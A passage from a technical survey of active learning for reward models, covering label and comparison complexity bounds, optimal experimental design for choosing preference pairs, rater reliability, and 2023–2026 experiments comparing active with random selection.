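| 0.1 | 1,100 | 100 | 11 times |
| 0.25 | 2,600 | 625 | 4.2 times |
| 0.4 | 4,100 | 1,600 | 2.6 times |

These numbers show proportions, because the bounds omit constant factors. For bands, the 1/ε term adds about 100 to the third column, which reduces the saving at ν = 0.02 to a factor of about three.

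Active choice therefore has an exponential advantage only for rules like thresholds, and only while ε is larger than ν. Once the learned rule is nearly as good as the best one, choosing which replies to label reduces the number of labels needed by only a constant factor. If the best rule made no mistakes, ν would be the raters' average error rate. At the error rates estimated earlier from agreement, 0.11 for helpfulness and 0.28 for summaries, that factor would be about nine for helpfulness and under four for summaries. If the chosen replies are harder and take twice as long to label, the reduction in labeling time is half as large a factor.

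For many years it was unclear whether every class of rules could achieve this saving. Earlier bounds, such as those that *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) uses for comparison, multiplied ν²/ε² by the disagreement coefficient, which can cancel the saving entirely. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed that coefficient from the leading term, so every class needs fewer labels, by a factor of order 1/ν. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that adapts to the particular rules and pool. It needs at most about log N times as many labels as the best possible algorithm for that problem, and the paper shows that doing better in general is computationally intractable.

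The saving is also limited for projects that label replies as they arrive. In the analysis in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), the number of labels requested includes a term proportional to ν times the number of replies seen, which is unavoidable in the worst case. With ν = 0.1 and 100,000 replies, that term is on the order of 10,000 labels.

Active learning has helped less in practice than the theory suggests. Castro and Nowak report that many active methods do well with few labels but fall behind random selection as the number grows, apparently because the first few labels mislead them. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active learning improved on random selection by only 1–4% when labels were scarce. Data augmentation, which creates altered copies of labelled examples, and semi-supervised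 learning, which also trains on unlabelled ones, gained up to 60%. Active learning still improved results when combined with these methods, so Werner and colleagues recommend it as a last step.

Nowak describes a procedure that limits the harm from a bad choice of questions. It uses a third of the labels for generalised binary search and a third for randomly chosen replies, and learns one rule from each. It uses the last third for replies drawn at random from those on which the two rules disagree, and keeps the rule that makes fewer mistakes on them. With n labels in total, the expected error of the chosen rule is at most √(3/n) above that of the better one, whatever the noise. For 3,000 labels, this is 3.2 percentage points. If the conditions for the noisy search hold, the number of labels needed is still logarithmic, up to a constant factor.

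### Combining labels with comparisons

People can also say which of two acceptable replies came closer to being unacceptable. Kane and colleagues show how much such comparisons can help when all answers are correct. With two features and a straight boundary, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 30 unlabelled replies at random and ask for a label on each.
2. Use up to 30 comparisons to find the accepted reply closest to the boundary and the rejected reply closest to it.
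3. Draw the tightest convex outline around the accepted replies. At the closest accepted reply, two edges of the outline meet and form a cone. Accept every reply inside the cone, and do the same for the rejected side.
4. Repeat with the replies that still have no label.

The inference in step 3 is safe because both edges lead from the closest accepted reply to others that are at least as far from the boundary, so any combination of moves along them stays on the accepted side. In each round, the algorithm labels at least half of the remaining replies with probability at least one half. Labelling 10,000 replies therefore takes at most about 27 rounds on average, or about 1,600 answers. Asking only for labels could take nearly 10,000 answers in the worst case.

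With three or more features, the worst case again requires a number of answers proportional to the size of the pool. Kane and colleagues show that growth is logarithmic again if no reply lies too close to the boundary relative to the spread of the data, or if each reply can be described in a limited number of bits. They connect these cases through the inference dimension, the smallest k such that any k replies always include one whose label follows from the labels and comparisons of the others. It is 3 for thresholds and 5 for straight boundaries in two dimensions. The number of answers needed grows with log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite, and is at least of order 1/ε if it is infinite. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that weak assumptions about the distribution of the data can also restore the reduction in answers in higher dimensions.

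Kane and colleagues' guarantees all require correct answers, since one mistaken comparison can produce a cone full of wrong labels. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach to noisy answers. In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) designed a different method to handle noise. They sort a batch of replies using comparisons, divide the sorted list into groups, and run a binary search over the groups to find the boundary. In each group they visit, they label a few replies and take the majority label.

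This reduces the number of labels needed to the number needed to learn a threshold, however many features there are. No method can do better, because comparisons alone cannot show where acceptability begins. Suppose there are 50 features, the labels have Tsybakov noise with κ = 2, and the learned rule may differ from the best one on 10% of replies. For linear rules and well-behaved data, learning from labels alone takes on the order of 50 × 100 = 5,000 labels. With comparisons, the total is on the order of 100 + 50 = 150 answers, about 100 of them labels. Both counts leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

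Comparison errors matter only if they place an unacceptable reply above an acceptable one. These errors can be persistent, contradictory or even malicious, but they must be rare. If the learned rule may differ from the best one on a share ε of replies, the share of random pairs with such an error can be at most of order ε² under bounded label noise, and ε^(2κ) under Tsybakov noise. For ε = 0.1, that means about 1% of pairs under bounded noise, or 0.01% under Tsybakov noise with κ = 2.

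The square arises because a few misordered pairs can cause many misclassifications. Suppose the sorted list puts a tenth of all replies, all unacceptable, just above another tenth, all acceptable. Only 2% of random pairs are in the wrong order, yet every possible cutoff misclassifies at least 10% of replies. Xu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is the square root of the share of misordered pairs, if the labels are used only to place the cutoff. Keeping the worst-case error to 5% therefore requires that at most 0.25% of pairs be misordered. The 11% error rate estimated for judgments of helpfulness is about 44 times that, although it also includes mistakes between two acceptable or two unacceptable replies, which don't affect the classification.

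## Choosing which comparisons to show raters

Developers who train reward models mostly collect comparisons rather than labels, and they can afford only a small share of the possible comparisons. The 1,024 replies in the earlier example form 523,776 pairs. Which pairs are worth paying for depends on whether the developer wants a complete ranking, a scoring rule or a single good reply.

### Sorting replies and finding the best one

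Suppose first that a rater errs with probability p = 0.25 on every comparison, independently each time. If all answers were correct, merge sort, a standard method that combines short sorted lists into longer ones, would rank 1,024 replies with at most 9,217 comparisons. With errors, each comparison can be repeated until one answer leads by 13 votes. This takes about 26 answers per comparison, or 240,000 in total, and makes each verdict wrong less than once in a million times, which is enough to keep the chance of a wrong ranking below 1%. Ranking more replies requires more verdicts, and each must be more reliable, so the number of answers needed for n replies grows as n log² n.

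In 1994, Feige and colleagues reduced the growth to n log n by inserting replies one at a time into a sorted list, using a noisy binary search for each. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* settles the constant too. For long lists, the number of comparisons needed is

n log₂ n × [1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))].

This comes to about 67,000 for 1,024 replies and p = 0.25. At p = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 2.28, whereas earlier results had shown only that it lay between 1.88 and 6.21.

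The first term in the brackets accounts for the comparisons needed to learn the order, which takes about n log₂ n bits. The second accounts for those needed to check every reply against its neighbour with an error probability below 1/n. The proof shows that the two terms add up, even though one might expect some comparisons to serve both purposes. It divides the sorted list into groups of about log n neighbours. Nearly all the information about the order has to come from comparisons between groups, and the checks have to come from comparisons within groups.

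Inserting replies one at a time can't reach this minimum, because each insertion checks the new reply against both of its neighbours. That doubles the second term and raises the total to about 80,000. The optimal algorithm instead sorts a small random sample, uses noisy binary search to place the other replies roughly between the sampled ones, and then carefully sorts each short stretch.

Finding only the best reply is much cheaper. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, proved that when the permitted failure probability δ is small, it takes about

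n ln(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p))

comparisons, or about 8,600 in the example with δ = 1%. Their method finds the best reply in a small random sample, compares every other reply with it, and holds a tournament among the few that seem better. The cost is proportional to n because any reply could be the best, so each one has to be ruled out. For δ as large as 1%, a further term of order n/I(p) also matters, according to the same team's *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023).

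Both tasks depend heavily on adaptive querying. If the buyer has to choose all comparisons in advance, finding the best reply and sorting the replies both take on the order of n² comparisons. Finding the best reply takes that many because only a direct comparison can show which of the top two is better, and nobody knows beforehand which two those will be.

A constant p is even less realistic for ranking than for finding a threshold, because a full ranking requires putting even nearly equal replies in order. For the logistic rater described earlier, telling two adjacent replies apart with 99% confidence took about 90,000 answers, and a list of 1,024 replies has 1,023 adjacent pairs. A scoring rule avoids the need for so many answers because it can give nearly equal replies nearly equal scores, and answers about one pair also help it score other pairs with similar features.

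### The information in one comparison

In the simplest reward model, a reply's score is a weighted sum of its features. Let θ be the vector of weights, and let x be the first reply's features minus the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers the first reply with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)).

Write y = 1 if the rater prefers the first reply and y = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to the weights is (y − q)x. Fisher information, the usual measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter, is the average of this derivative times its own transpose. The average of (y − q)² is q(1 − q), so one comparison contributes

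q(1 − q)xxᵀ.

If errors are independent, the contributions of all comparisons add up to a matrix M, and after many comparisons M⁻¹ approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights.

The factor q(1 − q) is largest for a coin flip, but xxᵀ grows as the replies become more different. With a single feature, the balance between the two is easy to calculate. Suppose two replies differ only in how many side effects they mention, and each additional one raises the score by 0.5:

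| Additional side effects mentioned | Raters who prefer the longer list | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.75 |
| 8 | 98% | 1.13 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 0.02 |

For any weight, the best comparison is one that raters decide the same way about 92% of the time, because q(1 − q)x² is largest when the scores differ by about 2.4. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.21 if the replies differ by one side effect and 0.08 if they differ by five. With a single feature, raters split evenly only when the replies mention equally many side effects, and such a comparison gives no information about the weight of a side effect.

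For the threshold searches, the most informative replies were those on which the logistic rater was evenly split. The same formula applies there, but the unknown is the threshold. Moving the threshold changes every reply's distance from it by the same amount, so there is no factor like x² to give distant replies more weight. Only q(1 − q) remains, and it is largest at an even split.

With two features, a tie can be very informative. Suppose one point of clarity is worth 1 and each side effect mentioned is worth 0.5. A reply that mentions four more side effects then ties with one that is two points clearer. Here x is large and q(1 − q) is at its maximum, so we can estimate precisely from the answers how raters trade side effects against clarity. Ties can determine the ratios between weights but not their overall size, because doubling every weight would leave a tie unchanged, so estimating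 the size also requires comparisons with a clear favourite.

### Design criteria

With several weights, M is a matrix, and a buyer needs a rule for deciding which of two matrices is better. Statisticians have several such rules, called optimal design criteria.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie. Each new comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + q(1 − q)s², where s is the standard error of the pair's predicted score difference, calculated from the comparisons so far (s² = xᵀM⁻¹x). A greedy version therefore chooses the pair with the largest q(1 − q)s².

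G-optimal design minimises the largest s² over all pairs in the pool, so that no predicted difference is too uncertain. In its greedy version, the next comparison is the pair with the largest s. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) lists it alongside D-optimal design for reward models.

All of these are hard to use at the start because M has no inverse until there are at least as many comparisons as weights, and a reward model can have thousands of weights. The Bayesian version of D-optimal design in *Reviving The Classics* avoids this problem by including prior information about the weights.

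Expected information gain applies the measure from noisy twenty questions to the weights. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. If one predicts that 90% of raters will prefer the first reply and the other predicts 10%, the overall prediction is 50% and the gain is 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, the overall prediction is the same but the gain is zero, because the answer would be a coin flip under either. Another common method, according to the 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, is to choose the comparison with the most uncertain answer, which would treat these two cases alike. When the posterior is close to normal, expected information gain ranks comparisons in roughly the same order as greedy D-optimal design.

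The factor q(1 − q) is awkward to use because it depends on the unknown weights, and some studies leave it out. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the resulting designs may not be optimal. Without the factor, the best comparison in the table above would appear to be the one with 20 additional side effects, which provides about 1% as much information as the one with five. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the weights after each answer and use the estimate to choose the next comparison.

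### When only the direction of each preference matters

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these criteria optimize for the wrong objective. Zhao and Jun want to predict correctly which reply raters prefer in every pair in the pool. For this, the exact size of a score difference doesn't matter if the difference is certainly positive.

The order of a pair is settled once the confidence interval for its score difference excludes zero. Zhao and Jun therefore choose comparisons to minimise the largest value of s/|θ·x| in the pool, where s is the standard error of a pair's score difference and |θ·x| is the size of that difference. G-optimal design minimises the largest s without dividing by |θ·x|.

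They also propose a simple greedy rule. For each pair, it takes the half-width of the confidence interval, subtracts the estimated distance from a tie, and asks about the pair where the result is largest. In the following example, the half-width is 2s, and each column after the third gives the score that one greedy method would try to maximise:

| Pair | Estimated difference | s | D-optimal, q(1 − q)s² | Zhao and Jun, 2s − difference |
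|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical replies | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.15 |
| A close trade-off | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| A clear favourite | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| An overwhelming favourite with unusual features | 6 | 2.0 | 0.01 | −2 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, which is the first. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the second, D-optimal design the third, and G-optimal design the fourth.

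These methods treat near-ties differently because they serve different goals. D-optimal design is for estimating all the weights, including their overall size, so comparisons with a clear favourite are also useful to it. G-optimal design guards against a large error in any predicted difference. Zhao and Jun's rule selects only pairs where the better reply is in doubt, which suits a model used to rank replies or pick the best of several. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the rewards, since it weighs them against the penalty for moving away from the original model. A reward model can order every pair correctly and still get these sizes wrong. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the language model trained on it.

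The rule's choice also depends heavily on the width of the confidence interval, and a wider interval makes the rule behave more like G-optimal design. The interval in their theorem is much wider than 2s. For 1,000 different comparisons and a 5% chance of error, it extends 7.8 standard errors to each side, and the rule would pick the third pair in the table.

Zhao and Jun prove that their greedy rule can save many labels in an extreme case. Suppose there are d kinds of pair, each depending on its own weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A G-optimal method queries all kinds about equally often until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule soon stops querying the easy kinds and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal method needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule 200,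 leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

A second, more elaborate algorithm has a guarantee for any pool without exact ties. It works in rounds, and after each round it stops trying to settle pairs whose estimated difference is above a cutoff, which halves each time. At the end, it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final model to the new answers alone, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for questions chosen based on earlier answers. This roughly doubles the number of questions in the main phase, and it helps only if raters answer a repeated question independently of their first answer.

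No algorithm with the same guarantee can do much better if score differences are moderate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the main quantity in Zhao and Jun's upper bound is at most 1.2 times the corresponding one in their lower bound if no difference exceeds 2. If differences can reach 5, the ratio can be as high as 19. If pairs can be arbitrarily close to a tie, the number of labels is unbounded, and much of the money may be spent settling preferences that hardly matter to raters.

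### Zhao and Jun's experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used Gemma 2, a small language model, to turn each reply into features, and trained only the weights on those features. Each method chose comparisons in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

Comparisons chosen by the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than those chosen by five other methods, including random selection. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but ended close to the greedy rule. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, which Zhao and Jun attribute to its not using the labels. But the version they describe does use them to estimate q(1 − q), so this can't be the whole explanation.

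They also had each reward model choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models, rather than people, judged the choices. By their judgments, the greedy rule led to better choices than every other method at all three labelling budgets, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

For the more elaborate algorithm, they used artificial data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs were close because their replies were similar, with feature differences only 0.15 times as large as in the easy pairs. By the formula above, comparing a hard pair gave only about a fortieth as much information in total. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing the hard pairs and did far worse than the other methods. Zhao and Jun's algorithm settled the most pairs, as expected, because the experiment counted how many intervals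 excluded zero and the algorithm is designed to make them do so.

### Learning while people use the system

A developer who wants only a good reply, or the best of several versions of a model, doesn't need to get every preference right. Zhao and Jun object that a reward model can identify the best of three replies and still misorder the other two. That error matters in a general scoring rule, but not to a developer who will use only the winner.

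Dueling bandits are the standard model of learning from comparisons while acting on what has been learned so far. In each round, the learner shows two options and observes which one the user prefers. Regret is the total loss from showing options other than the best. Under a common definition, the loss from showing an option is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half, and the loss for a round is the average over the two options shown.

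Suppose users prefer version A of a chatbot to version B 60% of the time and to version C 80% of the time. Showing A and B adds (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 to the regret, and showing B and C adds (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Showing A twice adds no regret but gives no information. If the learner picks both options at random for 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is about 133. Establishing with 99% confidence that A beats B takes about 60 answers if the error probability is known, which adds a regret of 3, and establishing that A beats C adds about 1. A learner that then always shows A has no further regret unless it made a mistake. Good algorithms keep comparing the leading options occasionally, so that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. These calculations assume that users' preferences stay the same and that nobody tampers with the answers.

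Regret is the right measure when real users see the options. Two bad replies do no comparable harm to a paid rater, so in a labelling project only the number of answers and the quality of the final choice matter. That quality is usually measured by the suboptimality gap, the difference in true reward between the best reply and the one the learned model picks. According to Zhao and Jun, typical guarantees for this gap and similar measures are of order d/√T, for d features and T labels.

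To find the best reply, the learner needs comparisons that reduce its uncertainty about the differences between contenders for first place. It doesn't need to determine which of two closely matched mediocre replies is better, whereas Zhao and Jun's algorithm would try to.

### Choosing whom to ask

The discussion so far has treated raters as interchangeable. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that three well-known RLHF projects modelled all feedback as coming from one person, even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

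The usual model gives each rater a reliability β. The probability of preferring a reply with score a to one with score b becomes 1/(1 + exp(−β(a − b))). A rater with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β almost always picks the better reply. A comparison now contributes β²q(1 − q)xxᵀ to the information matrix. The table gives β²q(1 − q) for four raters and two pairs:

| Rater's β | Scores differ by 0.2 | Scores differ by 2 |
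|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10.5 | almost 0 |

On the close pair, the most reliable rater is by far the most informative. On the clear pair, a rater with β = 1.2 is most informative, because that rater judges it correctly about 92% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that the most reliable rater isn't always the most informative one for estimating weights.

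Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications, benchmarks and theory have relevance 8, 5 and 1. One conference offers mostly application papers and another mostly benchmark papers. The first conference is better if application papers have relevance 8, but the second is better if they have relevance 6. A professor with β = 50 would prefer application papers in both cases, so the answers can't help the system decide. A less reliable professor would prefer application papers more often if their relevance were 8 than if it were 6.

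The less reliable professor in the example, however, has β = 0.01 and would choose application papers 50.75% of the time in the first case and 50.25% in the second. Telling the two cases apart with 95% confidence takes about 100,000 answers from this professor, but only about 30 from one with β = 0.8.

The argument also depends on why raters make mistakes. The frequency of their errors shows how close the options are if that closeness causes the errors, but not if raters lapse on 10% of questions whatever the options are. When only the direction of a preference matters, as in Zhao and Jun, the most reliable rater is always the best one to ask, ignoring cost.

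In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the learner picks the most informative rater for each question, but the comparisons are random. Freedman and colleagues also draw comparisons at random, but their learner plans several steps ahead to decide when a question is worth asking and whom to ask. In their simulations, the learner earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got a random one. It also beat simpler methods that stop asking after a fixed period. The second result is less impressive because the simpler methods relied on the professor with β = 0.01.

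Liu and colleagues choose the comparison and the rater together. For every pair and available rater, they multiply the pair's s² by the rater's β²q(1 − q). They pick the combination with the highest product, ask that rater to compare that pair, and re-estimate the weights. Each rater can have a different β for each topic, so the method can treat an economist as reliable on petrol prices but not on jazz.

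They simulated 20 raters and 10,000 possible comparisons with five features. After 1,000 labels, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was:

| What the method chooses | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comparisons and raters | 1.25 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 |
| Raters only | 2.16 |
| Neither (random selection) | 3.30 |

Choosing comparisons helped more than choosing raters, and doing both helped most. But none of the estimates was accurate. By the paper's definition of error, setting all five weights to zero would have given an error of 1.12, lower than the error of any of the methods.

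They also tried the method on PRISM, a collection of conversations that records who gave each rating, using 14 groups of annotators in place of individual raters. With batches of 50, the replies picked by the learned models had an average human score of 69.7 with joint selection, 69.3 with rater selection alone and 68.7 with random selection. Comparison selection alone, which ignores who will answer, did slightly worse than random selection, at 68.4.

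### Estimating reliability

These methods require each rater's β, which nobody can observe directly. Only the product β(a − b) affects the answers, so doubling every β and halving every score difference leaves the answer probabilities unchanged. Freedman and colleagues show that raters' relative reliabilities can still be estimated. If one rater prefers the better of two replies 88% of the time and another prefers it 73% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and 1, so the first rater is twice as reliable. Calculating their absolute reliabilities requires knowing the score difference. In a simulation with two raters whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell the raters apart but too large to measure the lower β.

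Liu and colleagues fix the scale by setting β to 1 for every rater on the first topic. Fixing one value for one rater would have been enough. Their choice also assumes that all raters are equally reliable on that topic, and if they aren't, the other estimates will be distorted. In simulations, the method worked well when they overstated reliability by random amounts of up to 3, but they did not test understating it.

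Different values can also be mistaken for low reliability, and vice versa. Freedman and colleagues assume that all raters share one set of scores and differ only in how well they judge them. Under that assumption, a rater who consistently applies another standard looks like one who often makes mistakes. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of reliability could lead a system to ask some groups less often and so miss their perspectives.

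A rater's reliability may vary from pair to pair. A comparison can be hard because the replies are about equally good, or because the rater doesn't pay enough attention to see the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone can't separate scores, attention and default biases. Attention only rescales the scores if it is the same for all pairs, but if it varies, there may be no set of scores that reproduces the raters' choices. The fitted scores then depend on which pairs the raters saw.

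Suppose raters prefer reply A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, because A is long and technical and they only skim it. The majority in each pair ranks A first, B second and C third. But if each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins only 57.5%. The model ranks A first if raters see A against B more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other two pairs. An algorithm that shows close pairs more often can therefore produce a different ranking from one that picks pairs at random, even with unlimited answers from the same raters.

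## Experiments on active selection of preference data

To test whether active selection saves labels in practice, researchers train the same model twice, once on comparisons an algorithm chose and once on comparisons drawn at random. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random selection in such a test, which used labels people had given earlier. Other experiments have found anything from large savings to none. Most of them used AI judges instead of people because human judgments are impractical when a study covers many datasets, models and selection rules, as Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues explain in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024).

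### Experiments before 2026

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by having people compare video clips one to two seconds long. Three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, predicted which clip a person would prefer, and the algorithm selected the pairs on which their predictions differed most. To compare this method with random selection, they used labels from each task's true reward instead of from people. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, summarise the result as an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues report that the method made performance worse in some tasks.

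Gleave and Irving tried a similar method on language, with real human labels. They took a public collection of comparisons between summaries and hid the labels. For each query, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one it scored as most informative. They tested three active rules, including one that chose the comparison with the most uncertain prediction and one that chose the comparison on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, models trained with any of the three rules did not predict held-out human preferences significantly better than models trained on randomly selected comparisons. They caution that an algorithm able to create new pairs of summaries might have gained more.

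Gleave and Irving then tested how well the ensemble's disagreement predicted its error. Measuring the error required the exact probability of each label, so they used labels from a model trained on the full dataset. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. If both quantities are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.36 means that the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 has an expected error about 0.64 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect signal. They suspect that the ensemble's members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

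Results in 2024 were more positive. Muldrew and colleagues worked with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward measures how much training has raised a response's probability relative to the original model. They first selected prompts on which the model's responses varied a lot, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. In models of about a billion parameters, the active methods raised the win rate by 1–6% on average.

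Muldrew and colleagues justify the preference for large gaps by saying that a model learns most when it is confidently wrong, but this can't fully explain the benefit. DPO weights each comparison in the update by the probability that the model gave to the opposite of the judge's answer. For a predicted tie, the weight is always 0.5. For a gap of 3, it is 0.95 if the judge contradicts the model and 0.05 if the judge agrees, so the average exceeds 0.5 only if the judge contradicts the model more than half the time. However, responses with a large gap also tend to differ more in other ways, which makes the update larger, just as larger feature differences made a comparison more informative in the earlier example about side effects.

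Two other methods from 2024 estimated uncertainty more directly. According to *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), Melo and colleagues' method looks for comparisons where the preference model is uncertain while keeping the prompts varied, and Dwaracherla and colleagues' method uses an ensemble to pick pairs of responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that the ensemble method significantly improved reward models, and that the gains reported in work of this kind are two to five times.

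### Two large savings in March 2026

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report a much larger gain. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. In place of human raters, they used a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It scored two responses, converted the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and chose between the responses at random with that probability. For each prompt, the language model generated 16 responses, and the algorithm selected the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. For a prompt to classify a text as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

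With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000. Active selection only partly explains this tenfold saving, because the methods also differed in when they updated the model. The standard method collected all its responses from the original model before training began, while the new one updated the model after every 64 choices. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated continuously but picked pairs at random. They call the gains from continuous updating and from active selection both enormous, but show the difference between the random and active versions only in a graph. The thousandfold saving they project at a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves.

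The second study is *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026). It draws responses to each prompt from 30 open models, ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble predicts the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction, a selection rule picks two responses, and an AI judge scores both from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The response with the higher average becomes the preferred one. No people took part. Melikidze and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each rule's comparisons in two ways, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the DPO model:

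| Pair selected | Responses to judge per prompt | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that are probably good | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Probably good and probably bad | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap under optimistic assumptions | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| A large and a small Qwen model's | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

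Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the third column and 0.02 in the fourth as noise. The fourth and fifth rows are their own methods. DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these methods did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones. The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough comes from this result.

These experiments offer little support for the theory of informative questions. The rule closest to that theory, which picks the most uncertain pair, did worse than random selection for DPO and no better, within noise, for reward models. The rule that picks two probably good responses comes from dueling bandits, where showing a bad response counts as a loss. It gave DPO two strong responses with little contrast between them.

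The rule in the last row uses no judgments, yet it produced the best DPO model. It labels the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. Much of the benefit for DPO therefore seems to come from the contrast between the responses rather than from what a judge's choice reveals. Active selection reduced the number of comparisons far less for reward models, which have to learn what the judge prefers. They needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

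### No consistent gain over random pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested the rule of Muldrew and colleagues on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote new responses throughout training, and the algorithm chose which of these to compare. The labels came from three reward models and three versions of GPT-5, again with no people involved. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions.

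Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. Averaged over three runs, the win rate was higher with random selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and task, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. When the full GPT-5 judged a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with actively chosen pairs, so active training left the model no better than it started.

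Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that even small gains would hardly justify the extra time. That is true when an AI judge supplies labels for a fraction of a cent each, but less clear for human labels, which can cost more than a dollar each. If the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle, so saving even one human label per cycle could cover it. But active selection didn't reliably save any labels, which is a more serious problem than its speed.

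The possible benefit of active selection was stability. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks after training on random pairs labelled by one reward model, and 12.4 points when another model labelled them. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points respectively. But the large average losses reflect a few disastrous runs. The 9.6-point average loss had a standard deviation of 15.9, which is about what would result if one run lost 28 points and two lost nothing.

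Active selection did not prevent large losses in every setting. On general instructions with a third reward model, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points with random selection and 9.4 with active selection. With another judge on the same task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points six times with random selection and three times with active selection. Since a single bad run can produce such an average, this is weak evidence that active selection prevents collapse.

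Oh and colleagues call the rule they tested uncertainty-based, but its second step picks the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Their results therefore provide no evidence about selecting near-ties and little about Zhao and Jun's rule, which selects pairs whose order is still in doubt, or about rules that select pairs on which an ensemble's members disagree. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method and that larger models might behave differently.

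### Sending only disputed prompts to the judge

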